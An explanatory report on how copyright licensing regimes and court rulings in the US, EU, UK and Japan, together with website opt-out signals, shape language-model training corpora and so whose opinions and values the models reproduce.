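# How data licensing rules could change whose values AI models represent

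## How training text is gathered and what it means for a model to represent values

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. These models learn from very large collections of other people's writing, such as news stories, encyclopedia articles, novels, forum arguments and computer code. That writing contains opinions, and a model trained on it is more likely to give some answers than others when a user asks, for example, whether the environment should come before economic growth. Most of the writing is also under copyright, so its owners have a say in who may copy it. Rules about copying for AI training therefore help determine whose writing a model learns from, and may in turn affect whose values its answers resemble.

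### What goes into a corpus

A model's corpus is the text a developer trains it on. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a large modern corpus contains trillions of them. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) explains that corpora are this large partly because most sequences of even three or four words are rare, so a program needs an enormous number of examples to estimate the next word.

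Much of this text comes from the web. The non-profit Common Crawl uses programs called crawlers to visit pages and save copies, and it publishes the results about once a month. Its August 2026 release holds 2.14 billion pages, or 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content. The June crawl covered 33.6 million registered domains, according to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

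Developers usually filter this raw material before training models on it. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined three widely used corpora derived from Common Crawl: C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The corpora's developers had automatically filtered out duplicate pages, low-quality text and personal details such as addresses. C4 comes from a single crawl in April 2019, while RefinedWeb draws on crawls from 2008 to early 2023. For the study, annotators labelled the sites by type. News, encyclopedias and social media were the main types among the sites that supplied the most tokens. Blogs, shops and organisations' own pages were more common among the many sites that each supplied fewer.

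A corpus that matched the web exactly would still not represent humanity proportionally. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 49.5% of websites were in English and 6.0% were in Spanish, the next most common language. Only about a fifth of the world's people speak English. Someone who has posted daily for ten years is also represented far more than someone who has never posted.

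Developers supplement web pages with books, code from public repositories, forum archives, academic papers and collections that they license from publishers. One well-known public example is the Pile, an 825-gibibyte corpus from the non-profit EleutherAI. Stoltz and colleagues note that EleutherAI has since stopped offering it for direct download because of copyright problems. Commercial developers disclose much less. OpenAI did not explain in its GPT-4 report how it built the dataset, and in its documentation for the 2025 GPT-OSS models it mentioned only "trillions of tokens, with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". Most of what outsiders know about what training text contains therefore comes from the open corpora, and conclusions about the leading commercial models assume that their training text is similar.

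### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

This penalty ties a model's opinions to the mix of its training text. Suppose 70% of the passages beginning "The city centre should be" in a corpus continue "closed to cars" and 30% continue "open to cars". If the model gives the first continuation probability *p* and the second 1 − *p*, its average penalty is −0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.7. The model therefore does best by reproducing the proportions in the text. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) make the same point about opinions in general in *A Roadmap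 to Pluralistic Alignment*, but caution that it holds only roughly, because the wording of a question can hint at an answer and a model can overfit repeated text. Removing half of the "open to cars" passages raises the first view's share to 0.70/0.85, and the best value of *p* to about 0.82, even though opinions in the city haven't changed.

A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour with example answers, human or AI ratings and written principles. These methods reward answers that raters prefer or that fit the principles. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that, unlike pretraining, they do not push the model to match the proportions of views in the text. A model's opinions therefore come from both stages, and copyright mainly affects pretraining.

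### Why copyright is involved

In most countries, copyright protects an original text automatically, without registration, and even a forum post can qualify. It covers the wording but leaves anyone free to repeat the facts and opinions. But training a model on people's opinions means training it on their wording, which involves copying the text at several points. The crawler saves a page, the corpus builder stores a cleaned version, and the training machines load it again. A trained model may also reproduce some passages nearly word for word. The law reserves the right to make copies to the copyright owner, so each of these acts needs either the owner's permission or a legal exception.

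Legal systems can handle that need in four broad ways, and the choice among them is the licensing regime.

| Regime | What the developer must do first | What the owner can do | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | Nothing | Cannot object to the training itself | None |
| Free unless opted out | Check for the owner's objection and respect it | Object, with a recognised signal | None, unless the owner objects and then sells a licence |
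| Individual licence | Reach an agreement with each owner | Refuse, or name a price | As the two sides negotiate |
| Compulsory or collective licence | Pay a standard fee, or sign with a body that represents many owners | Collect a share; under a compulsory licence, not refuse | At a rate from a statute, a tribunal or the collective body |

Real legal systems mix these four approaches. The European Union's text and data mining exception lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis, unless the owner has reserved that right. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may copy works for scientific research even if the owner has reserved the right. US courts decide fair use case by case, weighing four factors, so one act of copying may need no licence while a similar one does. Compulsory licensing is most familiar from music, where a US singer may record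 a cover of a released song without the songwriter's consent by paying a standard royalty. Text in the public domain is available under all four approaches.

An author who does nothing stays in the corpus under an opt-out rule but is left out under individual licensing. Individual licensing probably also excludes anyone whose work is worth less than the cost of finding them and drawing up a contract.

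### What "representing values" can mean

In its narrowest use, "representing values" refers to a model's default opinion, the view it expresses when nobody has asked it to take any group's perspective. It can also refer to the range of viewpoints and registers that the model can reproduce accurately when asked. (A register is a variety of language tied to a setting, such as legal prose or dialect speech.) Or it can refer to how closely the spread of a model's answers, when researchers ask it the same question many times, matches the spread of answers in a population.

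Sorensen and colleagues defined these distinctions more exactly. A model has *steerable* pluralism for a set of attributes, such as religions or political traditions, if its answer faithfully reflects whichever of them the user specifies. This definition treats range as an ability. A model has *distributional* pluralism relative to a population *G* if it is as likely as the members of *G* to give answer *y* to question *x*, or P_model(*y* | *x*) = P_*G*(*y* | *x*). *Overton* pluralism is named after the "Overton window", political scientists' term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model has it if its reply to a question includes every reasonable answer, meaning one that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it or that a significant part of the population would agree with. Such a model has no single default opinion on a contested question, but it still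 needs range because it must be able to reproduce each position it sets out.

A claim that a model represents people's values means little until it specifies which people. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give a hypothetical example in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other say yes. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still matches the overall 50–50 split.

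A model can score well overall while leaving out a small group's views. A common measure of mismatch is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1. If people divide 70, 20 and 10% among three answers and a model divides 70, 30 and 0%, the distance is only 0.1, yet the model never gives an answer that one person in ten chose. A licensing rule that removed most of a small community's writing might therefore hardly change a national average.

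### One survey question, judged three ways

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models' answers with national survey results in South Korea. One question was whether to put protecting the environment first, even if growth slows somewhat, or to put growth first, even if it does some harm to the environment. 68% of the Koreans surveyed chose the environment. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6-sol the same question 80 times in Korean, without assigning it a persona, and it chose the environment every time.

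The model's default opinion agrees with the majority, but its answers represent the spread of opinion poorly because they leave out the view of the 32% of people who put growth first. The total variation distance between the model's answers and people's answers is 0.32.

To test the range of the model's answers, the researchers had it answer as each of 640 fictional Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region. The share choosing the environment fell to 90%. Some differences between groups ran in the same direction as in the survey. Women favoured the environment more than men did, both in the survey (80% against 57%) and in the role-play (97% against 83%). But the role-play reversed the survey's pattern for education. Support in the survey was highest among people with at most a middle-school education, at 87%, and was 68% among those with graduate degrees, while the role-play figures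 were 86% and 98%. The human respondents had answered a differently worded questionnaire, which the pollsters reduced to two positions, but giving the model the original wording made the match worse, with 95% choosing the environment.

The model's answers to other questions in the same study were off in different ways. Asked whether the state should support families through tax benefits or cash, 56% of people preferred tax benefits, but the model without a persona never did, so even its default answer went against a slim majority. Asked whether adapting to climate change or switching energy sources should come first, the model chose adaptation 1% of the time by default and 97% of the time in role-play, compared with 70% of people. A model's default opinion is evidently a poor guide to what it will produce on request. Across eight questions, the role-played answers of all six models in the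 study differed from the public's by 23 to 31 percentage points on average.

The range of values that researchers find in a model also depends on how they ask. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) used 101 questions based on the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. GPT-5.4's distance from national answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.34 by default, 0.31 when it answered as a person from the country, and 0.27 when it predicted what such a person would answer. Prediction also came closest for two of the other three models. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found a related split in three open models. On 37% of questions, the answer a model was most likely to give in a group's role differed from the answer it rated most common when asked to estimate the percentage of the group that would choose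 each one. A model can therefore estimate a group's opinions fairly accurately and still not express them when answering in the group's role.

One of their results shows that a model can match a country's survey answers closely without having been trained on much text in that country's language. OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model that had seen virtually no Mongolian text, matched Mongolia better than it matched all but one of 66 countries and regions. This happened because Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, and the percentages that such models write down tend to be fairly even too.

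A model's range of values can also be out of date. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested four recent models on 40 countries and found that the models placed most countries close to their latest surveyed values but several years behind. Old training text would produce such a lag, though the study did not test the cause.

### From rule to behaviour

The idea that licensing rules change whose values models represent depends on four steps, any of which could fail: a rule changes the available text, the text changes the mix of authors, that mix changes the model's opinions, and those opinions change its behaviour.

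A rule changes the corpus only if developers obey it and cannot easily replace the text they lose, for example by buying a licence or generating substitute text with another model.

The lost text also has to come disproportionately from some groups, which is called a selection effect. Removing a random tenth of a corpus would leave the 70–30 split over cars unchanged. There are reasons to expect a selection effect. The legal scholar Amanda Levendowski argued in 2018 that copyright pushes developers toward legally safe but skewed sources, and some kinds of site opt out more than others.

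A model may still learn the opinions of authors missing from its training text. Newspapers quote people they disagree with, and a model can learn about a community from outsiders' descriptions, including stereotypes. Missing authors seem more likely to narrow the range of views a model can express than to change the opinion it gives by default, since a dialect or a minority tradition may have few texts to begin with and outsiders rarely write in it. The cleanest test would be to train two models that differ only in their training text. Comparing commercial models from before and after a change in the law gives much weaker evidence, because developers change their filters and post-training at the same time.

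The last step links a model's opinions to its behaviour. Post-training may overwrite a default opinion from pretraining, and the original mix of authors would then matter little for everyday answers. Post-training may also cover some languages and situations less thoroughly than others, and the original mix would then have the most influence where coverage is weakest. Survey answers are also only a proxy for behaviour, since people use these models to summarise disputes, draft letters and give advice. A model that picks "environment first" on a questionnaire will not necessarily tilt a summary of a planning dispute the same way.

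## What courts and laws now allow developers to train on

As of December 2026, the rules on copying text for training differ by country. In the United States, the copying is governed by fair use. The European Union allows it unless the owner opts out, and Japan allows most of it even if the owner objects. Some rules depend on how the developer obtained the copy, and others on whether the model's output competes with the original.

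### The four fair use factors

The US Copyright Act requires judges to weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the copyrighted work; how much of the work the user took; and the likely effect on the work's potential market (Maynard, Reichman and colleagues, 2025). The Act doesn't assign weights to the factors, but the first and fourth usually matter most in practice.

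Under the first factor, judges ask whether a use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original or adds something new. Google's book search is the standard example. Google scanned whole libraries, but people used the search to find books rather than to read them. In 2023 the Supreme Court made this test harder to pass for a commercial copy that serves much the same purpose as the original. The second factor gives people more freedom to copy factual writing than fiction. AI developers copy entire works, which tends to count against them under the third factor, but judges also ask whether the purpose required copying that much. Judges in AI cases disagree most about the fourth factor, because they differ on what counts as harm to a market.

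### Bought and pirated books in Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors, led by the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2024. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections such as Library Genesis. It later bought millions of printed books, many second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a pirate library was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported.

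Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative". The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books, and he compared the model to a person who reads to write something different. He also accepted the scanning, because Anthropic replaced each paper copy with one digital copy and did not distribute the scans. He did not accept the pirated files, because Anthropic could have bought those books and planned to keep the files permanently, including ones it had decided not to train on.

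The authors also argued that Claude would flood the market with competing books. Alsup answered that one could make the same complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. He also did not think the Copyright Act entitled authors to a market for licensing their books as training data.

### What buying and scanning makes available

If Alsup is right, a developer can train on a printed book without anyone's agreement, as long as it has a copy. A publisher that turns down every licensing offer still sells books to the public, and US law lets buyers resell them, so a developer can buy a used copy without paying the author or publisher. In that case, refusing to license has no effect on the corpus, and its contents depend on what publishers chose to print.

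To get a book into print, an author usually needed an education, a publisher's approval and enough paying readers in their language. Many languages have few printed books, and most people have never written one. Some self-published books exist only as e-books, so there is no paper copy to scan, and the sellers' terms often forbid copying the e-book.

Print preserves some views that other sources would lose, because local histories, devotional books and political tracts from before the web may have no online equivalent. Buying and scanning books would also keep work by writers who dislike AI companies in the corpus, whereas an individual licensing rule would let those writers refuse. Price and availability may affect which books are included, since a used bestseller costs a few dollars, while a small press's only print run can be hard to find.

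Library Genesis, a pirate collection, grew out of Russian-language collections and holds a great deal of academic work. A developer that replaces it with books bought in bulk from American booksellers probably ends up with a corpus that has more English-language text and less scholarship. This is a guess that only the developers' own lists of books could confirm.

All this rests on one trial judge's ruling. It does not bind other judges, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review it.

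### Who the Bartz settlement paid

Anthropic still faced damages for the pirated copies. Owners who registered their works in time with the US Copyright Office can claim damages without proving a loss, usually at least $750 per work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. With so many files, the total could have been enormous. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, and *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the court's approval to July 2026.

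A book qualified for payment only if it met all of these conditions:

- Anthropic had downloaded it from Library Genesis or a second collection, the Pirate Library Mirror.
- It had an ISBN or an ASIN, the identifying numbers that the book trade and Amazon use.
- Its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication.
- The registration came before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.

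About 482,000 works qualified for payment, at roughly $3,100 each before lawyers' fees. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million files, so even allowing for duplicates, owners received nothing for most of the books.

The registration condition excluded many authors outside the United States. Copyright exists without registration, so a publisher in Lagos or Lima has little reason to register its books in Washington. Its authors would have received nothing even if Anthropic had downloaded their books from the same collections. The money therefore went mostly to owners whose publishers routinely register American editions.

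Anthropic agreed in the settlement to destroy the pirated files, but this did not change what its existing models had learned. The copyright owners gave up claims about Anthropic's past conduct but did not license any future training.

### Market dilution in Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same federal district decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. He ruled for Meta, but wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He explained that Meta won because the authors suing it had made the wrong arguments.

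Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had objected to Meta's use of their books to train its Llama models. They argued that Llama could repeat their writing, but testers could not get it to reproduce more than about 50 words from any of their books. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria considered this circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the user had a legal duty to pay one, and the court still had to decide whether Meta had that duty.

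Chhabria thought a third argument, market dilution, could have won. A model trained on novels can help people produce huge numbers of new ones, which may take sales from human authors even if they copy nothing from the training text. He expected the effect to vary. Machine-written novels might barely affect Agatha Christie's sales, but they could keep an unknown crime writer from finding readers. He rejected Alsup's comparison of training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, because teaching children doesn't let one person produce countless competing books. But the plaintiffs had offered almost no evidence of dilution.

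The two judges also treated piracy differently. Both companies had used pirate collections, but Alsup judged Anthropic's library separately from the training, while Chhabria considered Meta's downloads together with the training they served. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that each decision depended on the facts and evidence in its case, and that neither set a national rule.

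Under a dilution test, the text that models can most easily replace would become costly to train on. This probably includes romance novels, recipes and routine travel articles. Forum arguments and the minutes of a village council would stay free because they have no market to dilute. A rule intended to protect professional writers could thus shift the free part of a corpus toward writing by amateurs and by organisations that publish at no charge. Professional writing would then be included mainly where developers paid for it.

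### When a lost licence fee counts as harm

The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, supported the idea of market dilution in a May 2025 report that does not bind judges. It predicted that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not. EconoTimes lists the considerations the Office named, including whether the developer acquired the material unlawfully, what the model does and how the developer deploys it, and the effect on markets for the works. The Office thought non-commercial research was most likely to qualify. It thought fair use was least likely when a developer copied from pirate sources to produce competing material and could reasonably have obtained a licence.

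The Copyright Office disagreed with both California judges, counting lost licensing fees as market harm where copyright owners already sell training licences or probably will. Where licensing a type of work is impractical, it saw no market to harm, which makes fair use more likely.

Under this approach, a private deal would affect people who had no part in it. Every licence a newspaper sells is evidence that a market for news text exists, which weakens the case for copying other newspapers without paying. News would become expensive, while writing by people too scattered to bargain with, such as forum posts, would remain free. Dilution would have much the same effect, but it depends on what a model can produce, whereas this test depends on whether owners have organised to sell.

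In 2025, at the trial-court stage of the US case *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Judge Stephanos Bibas wrote that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (Ballard Spahr, 2025). The copyright owner did not have to be using that market itself.

### The appeal in Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit affirmed Bibas's order. This federal appeals court covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), it was the first US appeals court to decide a case about training AI on copyrighted material.

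In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) described how ROSS tried to build a rival to Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. ROSS wanted its system to answer questions in plain language with passages from about ten million court opinions. Nobody owns the copyright in those opinions. To teach the system which passages answered which questions, ROSS hired a contractor that wrote some 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The contractor's writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's "headnotes", short summaries its editors write of the legal points in opinions. The passages they labelled great were usually the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes.

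The trial court found that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. ROSS argued on appeal that the headnotes were too close to the judicial opinions to qualify for copyright. The appeals court disagreed, because an editor had to choose which point to cover and how much background to include, as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reported.

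On the first fair use factor, ROSS pointed out that its users never saw a headnote. It had copied the headnotes only to train a system that returned only public text. The judges called this use "minimally transformative, at best", because both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. ROSS also cited cases in which courts had allowed programmers to copy code to make their software work with other software. The court wrote, in a line that Brinsa quotes, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Those programmers had no other way to make their software compatible, whereas ROSS could have written its questions from the opinions themselves.

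The second factor slightly favoured ROSS, since the headnotes were published and largely factual. The third did not help ROSS, even though it had taken only a tiny share of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, because it hadn't needed any of them. Brinsa explains that Thomson Reuters won on the fourth because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw. ROSS had advertised itself against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to it.

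In summarizing its holding, the court wrote that the headnotes were original and that ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor by using them for a highly similar purpose". The summary does not mention licensing markets. Some headlines drew a much broader lesson. Mills, for example, reports that under the ruling AI training is not fair use whenever a licensing market for the material exists or is emerging. That reading resembles what Bibas, the trial judge, wrote in 2025, but an appeals court does not adopt all of a trial judge's reasoning by affirming the order.

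Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's AI "was not a generative AI", meaning that it wrote nothing new. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers nevertheless expect parties to test the court's reasoning almost immediately in other AI cases. Madigan (2026) welcomed that prospect in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders. Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour wide access to their work, criticised the ruling in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), mainly over "merger", the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

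How far *Ross* reaches depends on how a court describes a model's purpose. ROSS sold a single product to lawyers. A general model writes code, explains tax rules and chats about football, and a judge could treat all of that as one new purpose or compare each use with the market it affects. If later courts choose the second approach, developers are most likely to need licences for professional reference works, because a model's answers to lawyers and doctors compete directly with legal summaries and medical handbooks. The court opinions that the headnotes summarise would remain free to use. A model trained only on free legal text would learn how judges write but much less about how editors explain the law.

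### US cases without a final answer

As of 5 November 2026, US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work, according to Williams's survey of the cases, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

*In re OpenAI* combines lawsuits by The New York Times, other newspapers, and book authors before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In 2025 he allowed the main copyright claims to proceed. Federal courts in New York must follow *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 appeals decision about photocopied journal articles. The judges in that case counted lost licence fees as harm if the market for licences was "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". News publishers have sold many training licences since 2023, so the argument about lost fees, which failed in California, has a better chance in New York.

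In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers object to the use of song lyrics to train Claude. Judge Eumi Lee declined in March 2025 to forbid that use while the case continued. She was reluctant to assume a market for training licences before anyone had decided whether developers need them. Anthropic says in the case that it needed nearly all the public text on the web. This is a claim of necessity, which the *Ross* judges contrasted with mere ease. If so, a developer cannot simply leave out works whose owners object. But needing a very large corpus does not prove a need for any particular song or website, and a court may ask whether the developer needed the specific works in the case.

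Other plaintiffs rely on laws besides ordinary copyright. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026 partly under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The forum site Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, partly over the site's terms of use. Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts, but Reddit controls access to the site. If such claims succeed, a platform could make its users' writing expensive to obtain even where training on it is fair use, and the users would have no say in the price.

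### Europe's exception for text and data mining

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive contains an exception for text and data mining, which the directive defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns and trends. Developers may keep their copies for as long as the mining requires. Owners who object must expressly reserve their rights, and for online text the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of an appropriate way to do so.

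Text without an objection is therefore free to train on, including for companies. Commercial developers must buy a licence to train on text with a valid objection. The exception does not cover pirated copies, because the developer does not have lawful access to them. Authors who remain in the corpus by default include people who approve of AI training, don't care or have never heard of the option to object.

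Owners cannot opt out of having their work copied for scientific research. A photographer sued the non-profit LAION for downloading one of his pictures while building a public dataset of image links and captions. The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in 2024 under the German version of the research exception. Companies have trained commercial image models on LAION's datasets. Material that an owner has reserved may therefore influence a commercial product indirectly, although a company that makes its own copies still needs a legal basis for them.

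Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4. They must also publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for this summary asks large companies to name the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Outsiders will learn more from these summaries about the major sources in commercial corpora than most developers have disclosed, but little about the small sites where minority languages and communities are most likely to appear.

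### Advocate General Szpunar on training and chatbots

Few people had heard of large language models when lawmakers adopted Article 4 in 2019, and some rightsholders argue that the exception was never meant to cover them. The first case about generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice raises the question of whether it does. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news sites, sued Google over its chatbot's answers about an article on a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice to interpret EU law. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar (2026) advised the Court in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* on 3 November 2026.

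An advocate general's opinion is independent advice that the Court often follows but does not have to. The Court usually rules several months after the opinion, so its judgment in this case would come in 2027.

Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing indicated that Google had trained its Gemini models on Like Company's articles. He discussed training anyway, but warned that some of his views are provisional. He considers training to involve copying in the legal sense, and his reasoning favours applying the mining exception in Article 4 to it. International copyright law allows exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner, and he found no reason in this test to read Article 4 more narrowly. If the Court agrees, European text will stay available for training unless its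 owners object.

Szpunar also examined whether EU copyright law can protect owners against training outside the EU. Copyright is territorial, meaning each country's law generally governs copying within its own borders. Many of the best-known models come from American and Chinese companies. If EU copyright doesn't cover copying abroad, a developer could avoid it by making its copies there.

Szpunar saw fewer obstacles to applying EU law to the chatbot itself. Google's chatbot can answer a question by searching the web, retrieving articles and passing them to the model with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Szpunar considered this an online use of press publications, over which EU publishers have a special right for two years after publication. He concluded that the EU can regulate it without applying its law outside its territory, and that Google's use was not clearly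 allowed without permission. In his view, whether the temporary copies need permission depends on the circumstances.

The distinction between training and retrieval affects whose views appear in an answer. A newspaper's older articles may have shaped a model in training, while its reporting on this week's dispute reaches users only through retrieval. If retrieval requires permission and training does not, chatbots' answers about current events may rely on publishers that have signed agreements and on governments, campaign groups and companies that give their text away.

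### Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan

A German court has ruled that the mining exception does not cover text that a model has memorised. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, since simple requests made ChatGPT repeat them. It held that memorised text counts as a copy inside the model. The ruling was open to appeal. Under the ruling, the legal risk is greatest for text that appears many times in a corpus, because models memorise repeated passages most easily. Developers can reduce that risk by removing duplicates, without removing a whole group's writing.

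In November 2025 an English High Court judge reached a different conclusion, that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store copies of the pictures it was trained on. The model is therefore not itself an "infringing copy" that its developer, Stability AI, could unlawfully import. On that reasoning, the judge rejected the main remaining copyright claim brought by the photo agency Getty Images. Getty had dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. UK law allows text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research, but under this ruling a company can train abroad and offer the finished model to British users.

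Japan's law is among the most permissive. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed people and companies to use a work for data analysis and other purposes that do not involve enjoying the ideas or feelings it expresses. Owners have no general right to opt out, but the exception does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm their interests. In 2024 guidance, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gave the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The agency also warned that training a model to reproduce the expression of particular works can fall outside the exception, because the purpose then includes enjoyment.

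### Four texts under three sets of rules

The table shows these differences for specific texts. The US column is based on the *Bartz* ruling, which other US judges may reject. The EU column describes the rules for commercial developers, on the assumption that Article 4 covers training.

| Text | United States, following *Bartz* | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A printed novel whose publisher refuses to license it | Free once the developer has bought a copy | Unavailable if the publisher has validly reserved its rights | Generally free |
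| A public news site that has opted out | Probably free to train on, if the developer can lawfully reach it | Unavailable without a licence | Often free, but riskier if the publisher sells its archive as data |
| A forum post with no opt-out | Probably free | Free | Free |
| A pirated e-book | Costly, because keeping the copy infringes copyright | Unavailable | Not expressly excluded, but official guidance tells developers to avoid pirate sites |

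The forum post is the easiest to use everywhere, while whether a developer can use the novel and the news site depends on the country. A developer that wanted a single corpus it could legally defend in all three places could keep nearly all the text whose owners had said nothing, but would lose much of the text whose owners had objected.

Developers can avoid some of these restrictions by choosing where to train, as the *Getty* case shows. The AI Act aims to prevent this. According to its preamble, companies offering models in the EU should respect European reservations wherever they trained the models, so that no company gains an advantage by training under weaker rules. Lawyers dispute how far this can be enforced, because a preamble guides interpretation but creates no duties. The provision could still affect people outside Europe, because training a separate model for one market is expensive.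 A developer that removes reserved text from its main corpus to comply removes it for users everywhere.

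## Who opts out of AI training, and what their absence removes

In the European Union, commercial developers may train on a text until its owner objects, so the text they lose depends on who objects. Several American companies also program their crawlers to respect objections, though US law may not require this. Owners object through technical signals, which some kinds of website use much more than others.

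### How a website opts out

Most opt-outs take the form of a robots.txt file, which a site keeps at a fixed address. A crawler that follows the convention requests this file before any other page. It finds the instructions for its own name, or for all crawlers if its name does not appear, and skips the pages listed there. A site owner who wants OpenAI's training crawler to skip the entire site writes "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /". To keep out Anthropic and Common Crawl, the owner has to add entries for ClaudeBot and CCBot. Crawlers may treat a missing file as permission to fetch everything.

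Site owners who refuse AI crawlers often leave out some crawlers' names or get them wrong. When Longpre and colleagues audited C4's largest sources in April 2024, sites that refused OpenAI's crawlers supplied 25.9% of the text, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic's and 4.1% for Meta's. About 4.5% of sites refused crawler names that Anthropic does not recognise but did not refuse its actual crawler, ClaudeBot. A refusal may therefore deny one developer text that its competitors can still collect.

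Robots.txt lets site owners block particular crawlers but not particular uses, so they can't allow search and refuse AI when one crawler collects pages for both. Such mixed-use crawlers account for more than a third of classified crawler requests, according to *terms.txt* (2026). A small site that blocks one can disappear from search results, which gives its owner a reason to allow AI training.

Newer signals state which uses the owner accepts. In 2025 Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, introduced Content Signals, which add a line such as "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no" to robots.txt. The TDM (text and data mining) Reservation Protocol puts a similar reservation in a separate file, in a tag on the page or in the header the server sends with it. Very few sites use it. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, studied the websites of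 five European countries and found such files on 1 to 173 domains per country.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, is working on a shared vocabulary for stating preferences about AI use. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) was still a draft in its August version. The companion proposal for attaching these preferences to web pages has expired, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page. An earlier attempt to settle the vocabulary ended without consensus. Even a finished standard would only provide a way to state preferences, because the IETF group is not building a way to enforce them.

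Website owners can also refuse AI training in their terms of service. Longpre and colleagues, who counted any ban on crawling, found that websites' terms restricted the use of 45% of the text in C4, while robots.txt files restricted about 5%. Lawenda counted only explicit refusals of text mining or AI training, and estimated that fewer than 0.1% of sites had one in their terms. Most crawlers ignore such terms, and European courts disagree on whether a refusal in ordinary language counts as machine-readable.

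### What crawlers do with the signal

Crawlers can ignore a robots.txt file. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) recorded which crawlers visited the researchers' own websites and what they fetched. Seven crawlers, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot, obeyed the file. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and crawled anyway, and 20 of 23 third-party crawlers never requested it. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) covered 130 crawlers over 40 days and found that they obeyed strict rules less often than lenient ones.

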